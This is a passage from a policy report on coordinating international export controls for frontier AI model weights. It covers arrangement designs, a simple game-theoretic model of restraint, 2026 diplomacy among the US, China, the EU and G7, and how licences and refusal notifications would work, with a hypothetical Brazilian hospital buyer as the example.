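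The regimes' members make political commitments, and the EU list has to follow those that its member states have accepted. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Arrangement had not adopted these commitments, and Cyprus, an EU member state, does not belong to it. But this wording allowed the Commission to put the blocked items on the common list, which took effect on 15 November 2025. Britain adopted similar entries a month later, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

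The last stage, from the member states' notice in May to the new list in November, took less than six months. The whole process took longer, since the American controls had come 14 months before the European ones. It also depended on earlier work within Wassenaar, where SIPRI points out that governments had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before adopting the controls elsewhere. No comparable draft exists for AI models, so states that want matching controls would first have to find a forum for writing one.

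### What the matching controls cost in legitimacy

The regimes' lists apply to all destinations and are based on shared security reasons. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular countries, or adopted to gain a strategic advantage, could weaken other states' respect for the regimes and for export controls in general. Such controls also bypass the technical review and information sharing that the regimes built over decades.

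China has made a similar complaint at the United Nations. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the General Assembly adopted China-sponsored resolutions stating that export controls place "undue restrictions" on access to technology for peaceful uses, especially for developing countries. In 2022 China left open the possibility of an alternative to the regimes, though the 2024 text was milder. Its position is awkward because since 2023 it has imposed broad export controls of its own on critical minerals and used them to retaliate against the United States and Japan.

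It is hard to say how much of the lost legitimacy comes from matching controls. The first resolution came before the agreement on chip-making equipment, and the Non-Aligned Movement had been complaining about export controls since long before that. The European entries, unlike the American chip controls, do not single out China, and they carry less political risk. But governments outside the group had no say in any of these rules and could reasonably doubt that the rules exist only for security.

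For AI, that doubt would matter most in the countries the controls are supposed to persuade. A government that sees a capability threshold as a way to protect American companies has little reason to copy it, or to stop its own companies from publishing a model above it. Publishing the test rules, the evidence for each listing and an explanation of the harm it is meant to prevent would help. Applying the threshold to every destination, including close allies, would also help, even if allies then qualified for easier licences.

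### Designs for an arrangement on AI

The table compares five ways of organising an AI arrangement. An arrangement can include China without restricting Chinese open-weight models, so the last column covers those models separately.

| Design | Members | Includes China? | Effect on Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wassenaar category | The present 42 states | No | None unless China copies the entry |
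| Small group of suppliers | The United States and allies, or the United States and China | Depends on the founders | None without China |
| Certified jurisdictions | Any state that meets common standards | Possibly | Keeps some products out of members' markets |
| Chip-based bargain | Chip producers and the states they supply | Probably not at first | Indirect, through the supply of chips |
| Agreement led by the United States and China | Those two, then others | Yes | Stops the training of new large models |

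**A Wassenaar category** would use existing meetings, experts and laws. SIPRI has suggested entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, and a category for general-purpose models would go further. If members agreed on one, the EU and many non-members would routinely copy it. China might too, because its reforms since 2020 have brought its control lists closer to Wassenaar's. But Russia could veto the category, and China could ignore it even if it were adopted. Suppliers would do better to agree on a text elsewhere first and then register it at Wassenaar.

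**A small group of suppliers** could act faster. In 2022 Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for a modern successor to COCOM, a proposal that China-US Focus links to growing US-China rivalry. For AI, such a group might consist of the United States, Britain and a few allies with good testing institutes. They could share secret test tasks, adopt matching entries and ease trade among themselves with an exception like IEC.

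The group's one serious flaw is that its controls on any given capability would last only about six or seven months if Chinese companies continued to publish weights that far behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. Allies already had most of what they needed to coordinate on chip-making equipment because their companies made the machines, but they don't have that advantage with models. A group that chose members by what their companies supply, rather than by their alliances, would have to start with the United States and China.

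The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* argues that like-minded suppliers need to coordinate better with each other and cooperate with states outside the regimes. An allied group could at least publish its entry requirements and offer China a status like the one the missile regime gives its adherents. China once accepted that regime's limits in roughly this way, though only under American sanctions.

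*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes **certifying jurisdictions**. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforced them on its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and models to them.

Civil aviation is the model for this. A UN agency audits each country's safety oversight, and the American aviation authority can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China uses the same international standards when it decides whether to accept foreign flight crews' licences. This shows that the United States and China can apply common rules when they expect the rules to protect their own citizens and trade.

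The proposal also deals with governments' reluctance to punish one another. A country would be certified only if its law already contained the trade restrictions, so members would have to act to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that agreements tied to trade were more likely to achieve their aims. That research examined treaties, so it is weaker evidence about informal regimes. They also warn that if one big market left, others might follow.

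Import restrictions would work better on companies than on criminals. A firm that sells medical software in a certified country has a reason to avoid uncertified models, but a gang that wants to hack a hospital has nothing to sell there and can download the same models for free. Even an honest regulator may not be able to tell which open-weight model a foreign company adapted, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. China's membership would solve these problems only if the common standards restricted publishing dangerous weights.

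**A chip-based bargain** would use access to hardware to persuade countries to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency to set safety rules and a Secure Chips Agreement to support it. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. A country that stopped complying would lose access but could regain it later.

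The main attraction is that few countries have to agree. Belfield counts five whose companies dominate the chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company, whereas the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a buyer cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

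Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because the two powers are hostile to each other, China is angry about chip controls and Western countries fear espionage. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales to China, such as screening customers. A bargain could add a condition on publishing the weights of models above the capability threshold.

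Events since 2024 have weakened the case a little. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for start-ups and open-source groups, but Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies now publish models only months behind the frontier, despite a shortage of chips. Withholding chips may slow them but has not stopped them. Suppliers also have trouble seeing what happens after a sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the present controls depend on governments being able to check who uses the chips, detect diversion through other countries and prevent access through the cloud, but provide no way to do so.

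**An agreement led by the United States and China** would start with the two main suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give them the first two seats on an executive council and add other states later. It would limit the number of governments that must approve changes so that the agreement can respond quickly.

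The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is much more ambitious than export licensing. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The largest Chinese runs have used about 20 times the 10^24 limit. The American and Chinese export thresholds of 10^26 are 100 times that limit, so developers would never train the new models that an export licence is meant to control. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

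They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but that if both countries stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These figures do not transfer exactly to an export control, which does not stop development, but they suggest that bringing in China could make a capability threshold last several times longer, provided that China also restricted open releases. At present it appears to intend the opposite, since its draft controls of October 2026 would grant automatic licences for open-source development.

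No design is both easy to start and highly restrictive. The allied group is the easiest to start, while the agreement between the two main suppliers would restrict the most. Trager and colleagues suggest connecting the two by letting a few states begin alone, partly because a small agreement that already works may persuade others to accept a broad one. For the draft entry, allies could adopt matching national controls and write the terms so that China could join without reopening the text. SIPRI has similarly suggested that members of the older regimes could reconsider China's stalled applications.

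### A decision rule for the draft entry

Trager and colleagues discuss several ways to keep powerful states in an organisation, including weighted votes and permanent seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves places on its board for the ten countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI arrangement needs something similar for the states whose companies develop the controlled models, but it should not give every member the power to block any decision.

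The clause might read:

A state joins when its law contains this entry and a testing institute has agreed to run the members' test for it. Members can change the harm the entry addresses by consensus. They renew the entry by a two-thirds majority, which must include every member whose companies have developed a listed model. A state outside the arrangement may declare that it applies the entry, and it then receives each new threshold score but not the secret test tasks.

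Under this clause, members do not vote on admissions, so one government could not keep a rival out as China did with India. A member without a listed model could no longer end the control by refusing to renew it. The United States and China could each still end it if both belonged, but the control would have little effect anyway once either stopped applying it.

With open admission, a government might join mainly to learn what the others test, so the institutes should keep their test tasks separate and share only results with new members. Requiring consensus on the harm would make it slower to extend the entry from cyberattacks to, say, biological weapons. If one member blocked the extension, the others could still adopt matching national controls, as the EU did with quantum computers.

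The testing requirement could shut out poorer countries, which seldom have an institute able to run such tests. They could use another member's institute or a shared one. Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for countries that cannot afford their own AI regulator. An international organisation would inspect companies for the government, which would still be responsible for punishing violations.

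## Keeping states with different interests in the arrangement

The draft decision rule does not prevent a state from dropping the entry after joining. Members will keep refusing licences only while that serves them better than approving the sales, and the governments that matter most want quite different things from AI.

### What each government wants

The United States wants to stay ahead in AI and to keep its best models from its rivals. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026, after talks in Washington with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said the American lead was a year or more and told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up". His estimate seems too high, since Chinese open models are only months behind.

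The US government also wants American companies to sell abroad. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Trump has since said that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

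China wants to keep its core technology at home while its cheap open models spread abroad. It also fears misuse of AI. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes a September article in which the head of China's spy agency warned that American models could turn software flaws into weapons against Chinese infrastructure.

China would rather write AI rules than adopt another country's. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that during the G7 summit in June, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation. The organisation began in July with 29 members, including Russia and Pakistan. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that before serious talks with Washington, the United States must first show that safety rules bind its own companies. A published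 threshold could meet that demand, but the American threshold cannot because it is classified.

The EU, Britain and Japan want the newest models and protection from a sudden cut-off. *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in G7 countries last year were American. Europe also depends on China for critical minerals, so it has reason to avoid any arrangement that Beijing would treat as hostile. Japan has more to bargain with than most buyers because Washington needs it to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

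The Gulf states and India do not lead in building models, but they have customers, and the Gulf also has money and energy for data centres. They want a say in the rules because the rules will decide what hardware they can buy. India already lacks a say in nuclear export rules because the Nuclear Suppliers Group still excludes it. When India signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November, Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* said the true test would be whether partners got better access to chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure.

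### A simple model of restraint

Suppose N states could each supply a dangerous model but have agreed not to. If one of them started selling, it would be the only seller in the first period and would earn g. The others would then see no point in holding back, so from the next period all N states would share the trade and each would earn g/N per period.

Nobody can recall the model once it has spread, so the seller suffers harm h in every period from then on, for example from criminals who use the model to attack the seller's own banks and hospitals. The state gives the next period a weight of δ. If δ is 0.8, a loss next period counts 80% as much as the same loss now.

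A state that holds back earns nothing and suffers nothing. A state that sells gets, in total,

g + δg / (N(1 − δ)) − h / (1 − δ)

Restraint pays if this total is zero or less, which means that

h ≥ (1 − δ)g + δg/N

With g = 10, N = 4 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 2 + 2 = 4. A state with h = 6 refuses the sale, and a state with h = 2 sells.

With only two suppliers, the line rises from 4 to 6 because each would keep half the trade after restraint failed. A bargain between the United States and China would require persuading fewer governments, but each would have more to gain by breaking it.

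If an outsider or an open release spreads the model anyway, the harm comes whatever the state does, and restraint only loses money. More often, members will expect an open model to catch up eventually. Suppose it is two periods away and will end the paid trade when it arrives. Selling now earns 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 12, but it also brings the harm forward by two periods, which adds h + 0.8h = 1.8h of harm. Restraint is then the better choice only if h is at least 6.7, so the state with h = 6 now sells too. Members therefore have less reason to respect a threshold that will soon be obsolete.

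### How well the model fits 2026

Nobody can measure g or h for a real government, so events can only show whether the model points in the right direction.

The theoretical model fits the American order of June fairly well. The United States restricted one company's models even though, according to Anthropic, rival models could do the disputed task as well. The theoretical model predicts that restraint in such a case will cost money and achieve little, and the government dropped the order after 18 days. But Anthropic had also made concessions by then, so the order's cost may not have been the deciding factor.

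The model also explains why leading American companies hold back their weights even without an international agreement. They earn their money from remote access, so g for the weights themselves is small.

For China, g consists more of influence than of sales. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, which lets developers choose among models. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards closing its most capable models, but the October draft promised automatic licences for open releases, which suggests that officials still think the benefits exceed the harm. A serious attack on a Chinese bank using a Chinese open model might change their minds. But this reasoning infers h from China's actions, so it cannot count as a test of the theoretical model.

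The model's biggest omission is rivalry between states. It includes only the harm that a state suffers from misuse, but the United States also treats a Chinese gain as an American loss, so it will refuse some sales to China that meet the formula's criteria.

The model also treats each state as a single seller, though companies receive the income and the public suffers most of the harm, so a company will often want to sell when its government would not. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, describes competition at both levels in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*: companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries face the same pressure from each other.

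### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the United States had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Osmonbekov that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

At the opening dinner, delegates asked the American side, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters because exempting a country such as Germany would be a promise to another government, whereas Washington could revise a list of approved customers such as Siemens on its own.

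The Europeans argued from mutual interest. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed out that the two sides already used each other's technology and had connected financial systems. The National reported that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington. President Macron of France said more bluntly that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

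In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the partner scheme was still under discussion.

Macron expected progress within weeks. But Washington's late-June list of trusted users included only American ones, and Washington withdrew the order days later, so there was no longer a restriction to exempt partners from. The allies regained access to Fable 5 but received no assurance about the next model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that talk of a scheme for certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without.

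### Europe's partial recovery of Mythos

No EU organisation was among the roughly 40 that first received Mythos in April. In late May, after lobbying from Brussels, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The June order then cut ENISA off, while some early corporate testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

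ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, ten weeks after the American government lifted its restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes part of the delay to months of negotiation over the type and scope of access. ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1, a newer version that already existed by 10 September.

Neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was a sign of things to come, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). Other companies were more open. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

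A promise between governments would have protected Europe from the June order but not from the slow negotiations that followed, because Anthropic was free to choose its testers. If members want joining to give them access, the supplier states will have to make access a condition of their companies' export licences. The condition should cover each developer's current model, since access to a named version loses much of its value when a newer one is released.

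### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group, which began in December 2025, had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by June. Bean also reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

Ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and define such technologies to include software and knowledge whose illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Model weights could easily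 fit that description. But the declaration contains no control list or capability threshold, and the signatories did not promise to require export licenses.

The definition also covers technology that would give hostile actors "undue economic leverage" over the signatories. Members of a regime who want outsiders to copy their controls should leave out that phrase, because it invites suspicion that the controls are meant to protect market share. VOA (2026) paraphrased China's foreign ministry as responding to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

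Signing did not exempt states from American controls. The new American chip rule of the same month applies to Singapore, one of the ten signatories. Taiwan and the Netherlands, both essential to making those chips, did not sign.

The most useful part of the declaration for an arrangement on models is its plan for working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. India and the Gulf signatories would have seats in that group, which could discuss a draft entry before anyone proposed it to a larger forum.

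### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. Little had happened by mid-September. At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of talks by November and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

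The channel is a modest step. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that it has no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's development of AI. The article compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They used the hotline during two Middle East wars, and in 1987 they agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks. That history is encouraging, but the agreement on the centres came 24 years after the hotline, and a capability threshold may last only six months.

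On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shared testing method would have been useful for drafting thresholds. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

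Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

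The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting Xi's view that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit, but afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls continued, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

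None of the year's agreements commits a government to license or refuse the export of a model. The table shows the closest each came to doing so.

| Agreement | Main result | Nearest thing to a commitment on model exports |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, June | Studies of AI's economic effects | Talk of exempting trusted partners from an American ban |
| ENISA's access, September | EU tests of Mythos 5 | One company's permission for one version |
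| Washington summit, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | A Chinese statement about jointly preventing misuse |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | Shared definitions and planned working groups | A general aim of protecting software and knowledge |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | Human involvement in military decisions | None |

### Inducements and penalties

In the simple model, the reluctant member (h = 2) would earn 20 by selling but suffer harm worth 10, for a net gain of 10. If it sold, the state with h = 6 would suffer harm worth 30 and recover at most 10 by joining the trade. That state could therefore pay the reluctant member 10 not to sell and still be better off.

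The payment could be benefits that last as long as membership does. If a state that breaks the rules loses these benefits from the next period on, they must be worth at least 2.5 per period to prevent the sale. A single penalty in the next period would have to be 12.5, more than the seller earns in its best period. If the other states discover only half of such sales, both figures double.

**Access to models** is what Europe, Britain and Japan want most, and the supplier states can easily provide it remotely. But access that can be withdrawn suddenly is worth much less than secure access. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that the June order interrupted research at European institutions and increased calls for Europe to build its own systems. MacCarthy argues that other countries, having seen this "kill switch", will be hard to persuade to give up Chinese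 models.

An arrangement could repair some of the damage by requiring a supplier to give members 30 days' notice and share its evidence before it cuts off remote access. In an emergency, the supplier could restrict the dangerous function immediately and leave the rest of the service running. The United States may dislike this limit on its freedom, but without it, remote access will give allies little reason to stay in the arrangement.

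Access would do much less to keep China in the arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict use of their models there, and MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's.

**Sharing defensive findings** would require even less of members. They could tell one another about flaws that their most capable models discover, so that hospitals and banks could protect themselves early. But an unfixed flaw can also be used in an attack. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, and foreign governments may well wonder which flaws the Americans keep to themselves. Reporting each flaw first to whoever maintains the software would reduce the danger, but it would also weaken the incentive to remain a member, because non-members would receive the fix too. Members' remaining advantage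 could be advance warning, perhaps of a few days.

Chips matter most to India and the Gulf states, and are harder to offer to China. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that it had ordered few while it built up its own industry. Selling China better chips would be more tempting to it, but would conflict with the American aim of staying ahead. It would also help Chinese developers train better open models, so the offer makes sense only if China accepts limits on publishing model weights.

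The two countries have already traded concessions of this kind. The United States eased some chip controls and China suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. China later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Short terms like these suit governments that distrust each other, because either can let its concession lapse if the other breaks its word. They would suit an agreement on publishing model weights less well, because a developer could permanently release a model during a single lapse.

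Penalties are easy to impose on a small state, but a large one may retaliate. China could answer an American penalty with a painful one of its own, because it processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to estimates in Hindustan Times.

A narrower penalty would apply to the model itself. MacCarthy suggests that the United States require cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed safety tests before hosting them. This would take customers away from uncertified developers without starting a trade war. But it would inconvenience American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which reportedly use Chinese models, and like an import ban, it would do little to stop criminals.

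For most members, withdrawing benefits is a better sanction than a fine. If a state ignored the threshold, the institutes could first stop sharing new test results with it, and the other members could then stop granting it easier licences. Governments are more likely to impose a mild penalty than a ruinous one, and more likely to join an arrangement if the penalty they might face is mild.

### A bargain about criminals

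Rivals who agree on little else may still both want to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. Reddy makes this argument about cyberattacks. The United States and China would each value a model that strengthened its own cyber operations, but neither gains if every malicious group has one. Under an arrangement on this basis, the two governments would control who else gets the models but would not have to limit their own use of AI.

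Reddy thinks that common testing methods could help the two sides agree on a threshold for offensive cyber capabilities, above which providers might have to verify customers' identities and monitor their use. A safety framework published in China on 14 September favours cooperation on evaluation methods, which suggests some Chinese support for common testing. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, but that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging risks to both countries.

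The shared interest has limits, because a government may tolerate a gang that attacks only its rivals. More importantly, identity checks don't control who uses weights that anyone can download, so the bargain would have to restrict open releases. American companies would give up almost nothing, since they already keep their best models closed, but China would give up part of its strategy for winning users abroad. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks, so Beijing could easily see a rule against open weights as an American commercial demand. Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as chips or a binding limit on its own companies.

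Trump's adviser David Sacks rejects the approach because nobody could check whether China was complying. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September. War on the Rocks raises a similar problem for AI arms control, since cheating is hard to detect and states are reluctant to disclose what their systems can do.

The objection that a state could cheat undetected is strong against a limit on development, because a laboratory can train a model in secret. It is much weaker against a promise not to publish weights above a capability threshold, because American testers could download a new Chinese model and measure it within days. If the model exceeded the threshold, they would know that China had broken the agreement. A first breach could still do lasting damage, since the weights could not be recovered, but Washington could withdraw whatever it had given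 in exchange.

Sacks's argument is stronger for private transfers. If a Chinese or American company quietly sold model weights to a broker in a third country, the other country's government might never find out.

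## Licensing exports and checking that members keep the rules

Most exporters will apply for a licence, though a company that secretly sells weights to a broker will not. Suppose a group of twelve hospitals in Brazil, which in this example is not a member, wants the weights of a listed model from a developer in a member state. The hospitals would run the model on their own servers. Doctors would use it to summarise patient records, which the group does not want to send abroad, and technicians would use it to search the billing software for flaws.

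### The hospitals' application

The developer classifies the model first. Its training compute is above the filter, so the developer runs the members' test, and the model completes 212 of the 400 tasks, or 53%. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 58%. Because the upper end is above 50%, the weights need a licence.

The national testing institute then confirms the score, which can be quick when the developer's own result puts the model on the list. The institute should spend more time on models that developers report as falling just short. For example, if a model's true success rate were the 40% its developer reported, it would score 52% or higher on the institute's 100 randomly chosen tasks only about 1% of the time.

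The institute also records a hash of the weights, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. The licence can quote the hash, so an inspector can later check whether the hospitals are running the model the institute tested. Compressing a model to fit on fewer chips also changes the hash, so the licence would have to list the hash of every approved version.

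Officials next review the buyer. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list factors that work almost as well for models as for pathogens. They include whether another government has refused the buyer before, whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases, what part brokers play in the deal, and whether the buyer can store the item securely. The hospitals have an honest purpose and a clean record, but secure storage is a problem because criminal gangs often attack the computer systems of hospitals, which tend to run old software and cannot stop work for long.

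An official should also ask why the hospitals need this model. A model below the threshold can probably summarise records just as well, and it needs no licence. Only the search for software flaws requires the listed model, and technicians could do that through a remote account without sending any patient data.

If the hospitals still want the weights, the authority can attach conditions. It might require encrypted storage, a short list of people who can open the file, a new test after any further training, prompt reports of break-ins, and permission before the hospitals pass the weights to anyone else. It would also want the right to inspect the hospitals. Nuclear suppliers can rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect their customers, but no such body exists for AI, so the Brazilian government would have to let foreign inspectors in or carry out the inspections itself.

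The commitments that the US Commerce Department obtained from Anthropic in June 2026 were much looser. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the licence requirement. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The quoted terms contain no deadlines or measurements, so an inspector would struggle to prove a breach. A licence could cover the hospitals' staff as a group. The department's earlier letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, did this for the foreign employees of approved organisations.

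The table compares the licence that the hospitals want with supervised remote access.

| | Weights on the hospitals' servers | Supervised remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Stay in the hospitals | Go to the provider if doctors use the model on them |
| After a break-in | The thief can keep a copy of the model | The thief can use the account until the provider closes it |
| Safeguards | Anyone with the weights can remove them | The provider maintains them |
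| Evidence of misuse | The hospitals' own logs | The provider's record of every request |
| When permission ends | The hospitals promise to delete all copies | The provider closes the account |
| If relations sour | The model keeps working | The service can stop overnight |

On these facts, the authority should refuse to license the export of the weights and offer the technicians remote access instead. The hospitals could reasonably object to the last row after what happened to foreign users of Fable 5, but a promise of notice before any cut-off would partly address their objection.

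The developer could also run the model on sealed servers in a Brazilian data centre and keep the decryption keys. Patient records would then stay in Brazil, and the hospitals would never hold usable weights. If the servers used the advanced chips that the United States began to control for Brazil in November, those chips would need a separate licence. SIPRI notes that states differ in how they apply export controls to cloud services, so whether the developer would be exporting the model to the hospitals depends on national law.

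Canada does not control AI models, but its November 2025 guidance on storing other controlled technology in the cloud offers a workable test for when a transfer occurs. According to Cassels' *Export Controls on Software, Transfers in the Cloud, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transfer occurs once there is a "reasonable possibility" that somebody abroad could examine the technology in usable form. That means more than a mere possibility but less than a likelihood, and holding the decryption keys can be enough. By this standard, the hospitals would receive the weights if their administrators had the keys, even if nobody opened the file.

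### What members tell each other about refusals

After a refusal, the hospitals may ask a developer in another member state for a similar model. The second government can still approve the sale, but it should know about the refusal first. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set time limits for reporting refusals, which depend on whether the item is on the ordinary dual-use list or one of its two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List.

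| What a member reports | Items | Time limit | Is the buyer named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Whole dual-use list | Twice a year, as totals | No |
| Each refusal | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | Yes |
| Licences issued or transfers made | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Twice a year, as totals | No |
| Approval of an "essentially identical" deal that another member refused in the last three years | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | Not specified |

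These rules let a member approve a sale that another member has refused, without consulting that member. The approving member reports its decision only after granting the licence. Members report only exports to non-members, so a sale to a buyer in another member country goes unreported, even if the buyer is a shell company.

Suppose one member refuses an export to the hospitals on 1 March and waits the full 60 days, until 30 April, to tell the others. A second member, unaware of the refusal, approves a similar application on 20 March, and the developer sends the weights that night. The second member has until 19 May to report the approval, so the first may learn of the sale 79 days after its own refusal, even though both have kept the rules. If open models catch up at cyberattacks in about six months, more than two-fifths of the control's useful life will have passed by then.

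Two other regimes require a government to consult any member that has refused an export before approving the same export itself, though the government still makes its own decision. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) describes a 1992 procedure of this kind for dual-use goods. The Australia Group has a similar rule for "essentially identical" exports, which means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment of similar specification and performance, going to the same consignee.

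The Australia Group's definition is too narrow for models in one respect, because a buyer could apply again through a subsidiary. The rule also leaves out refusals under catch-all controls. That would be a mistake for AI, since a gang that one member has identified is dangerous even with a model that scores slightly below the threshold. An AI arrangement could use a clause like this:

A member that refuses a transfer of model weights, whether or not the model is listed, tells the other members within five working days. It names the buyer and gives the model's test score and its reason for refusing. For the next year, no member approves a transfer of listed weights to that buyer, or to a company under the same control, without first consulting the member that refused. That member must reply within ten working days.

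A ten-day wait would give the other members time to object or to suggest remote access instead, though a determined government could still sell afterwards. Officials would need to keep the notices from their own companies, because a rival developer could learn from a refusal notice that a customer is looking for a supplier.

### Finding a transfer that nobody reported

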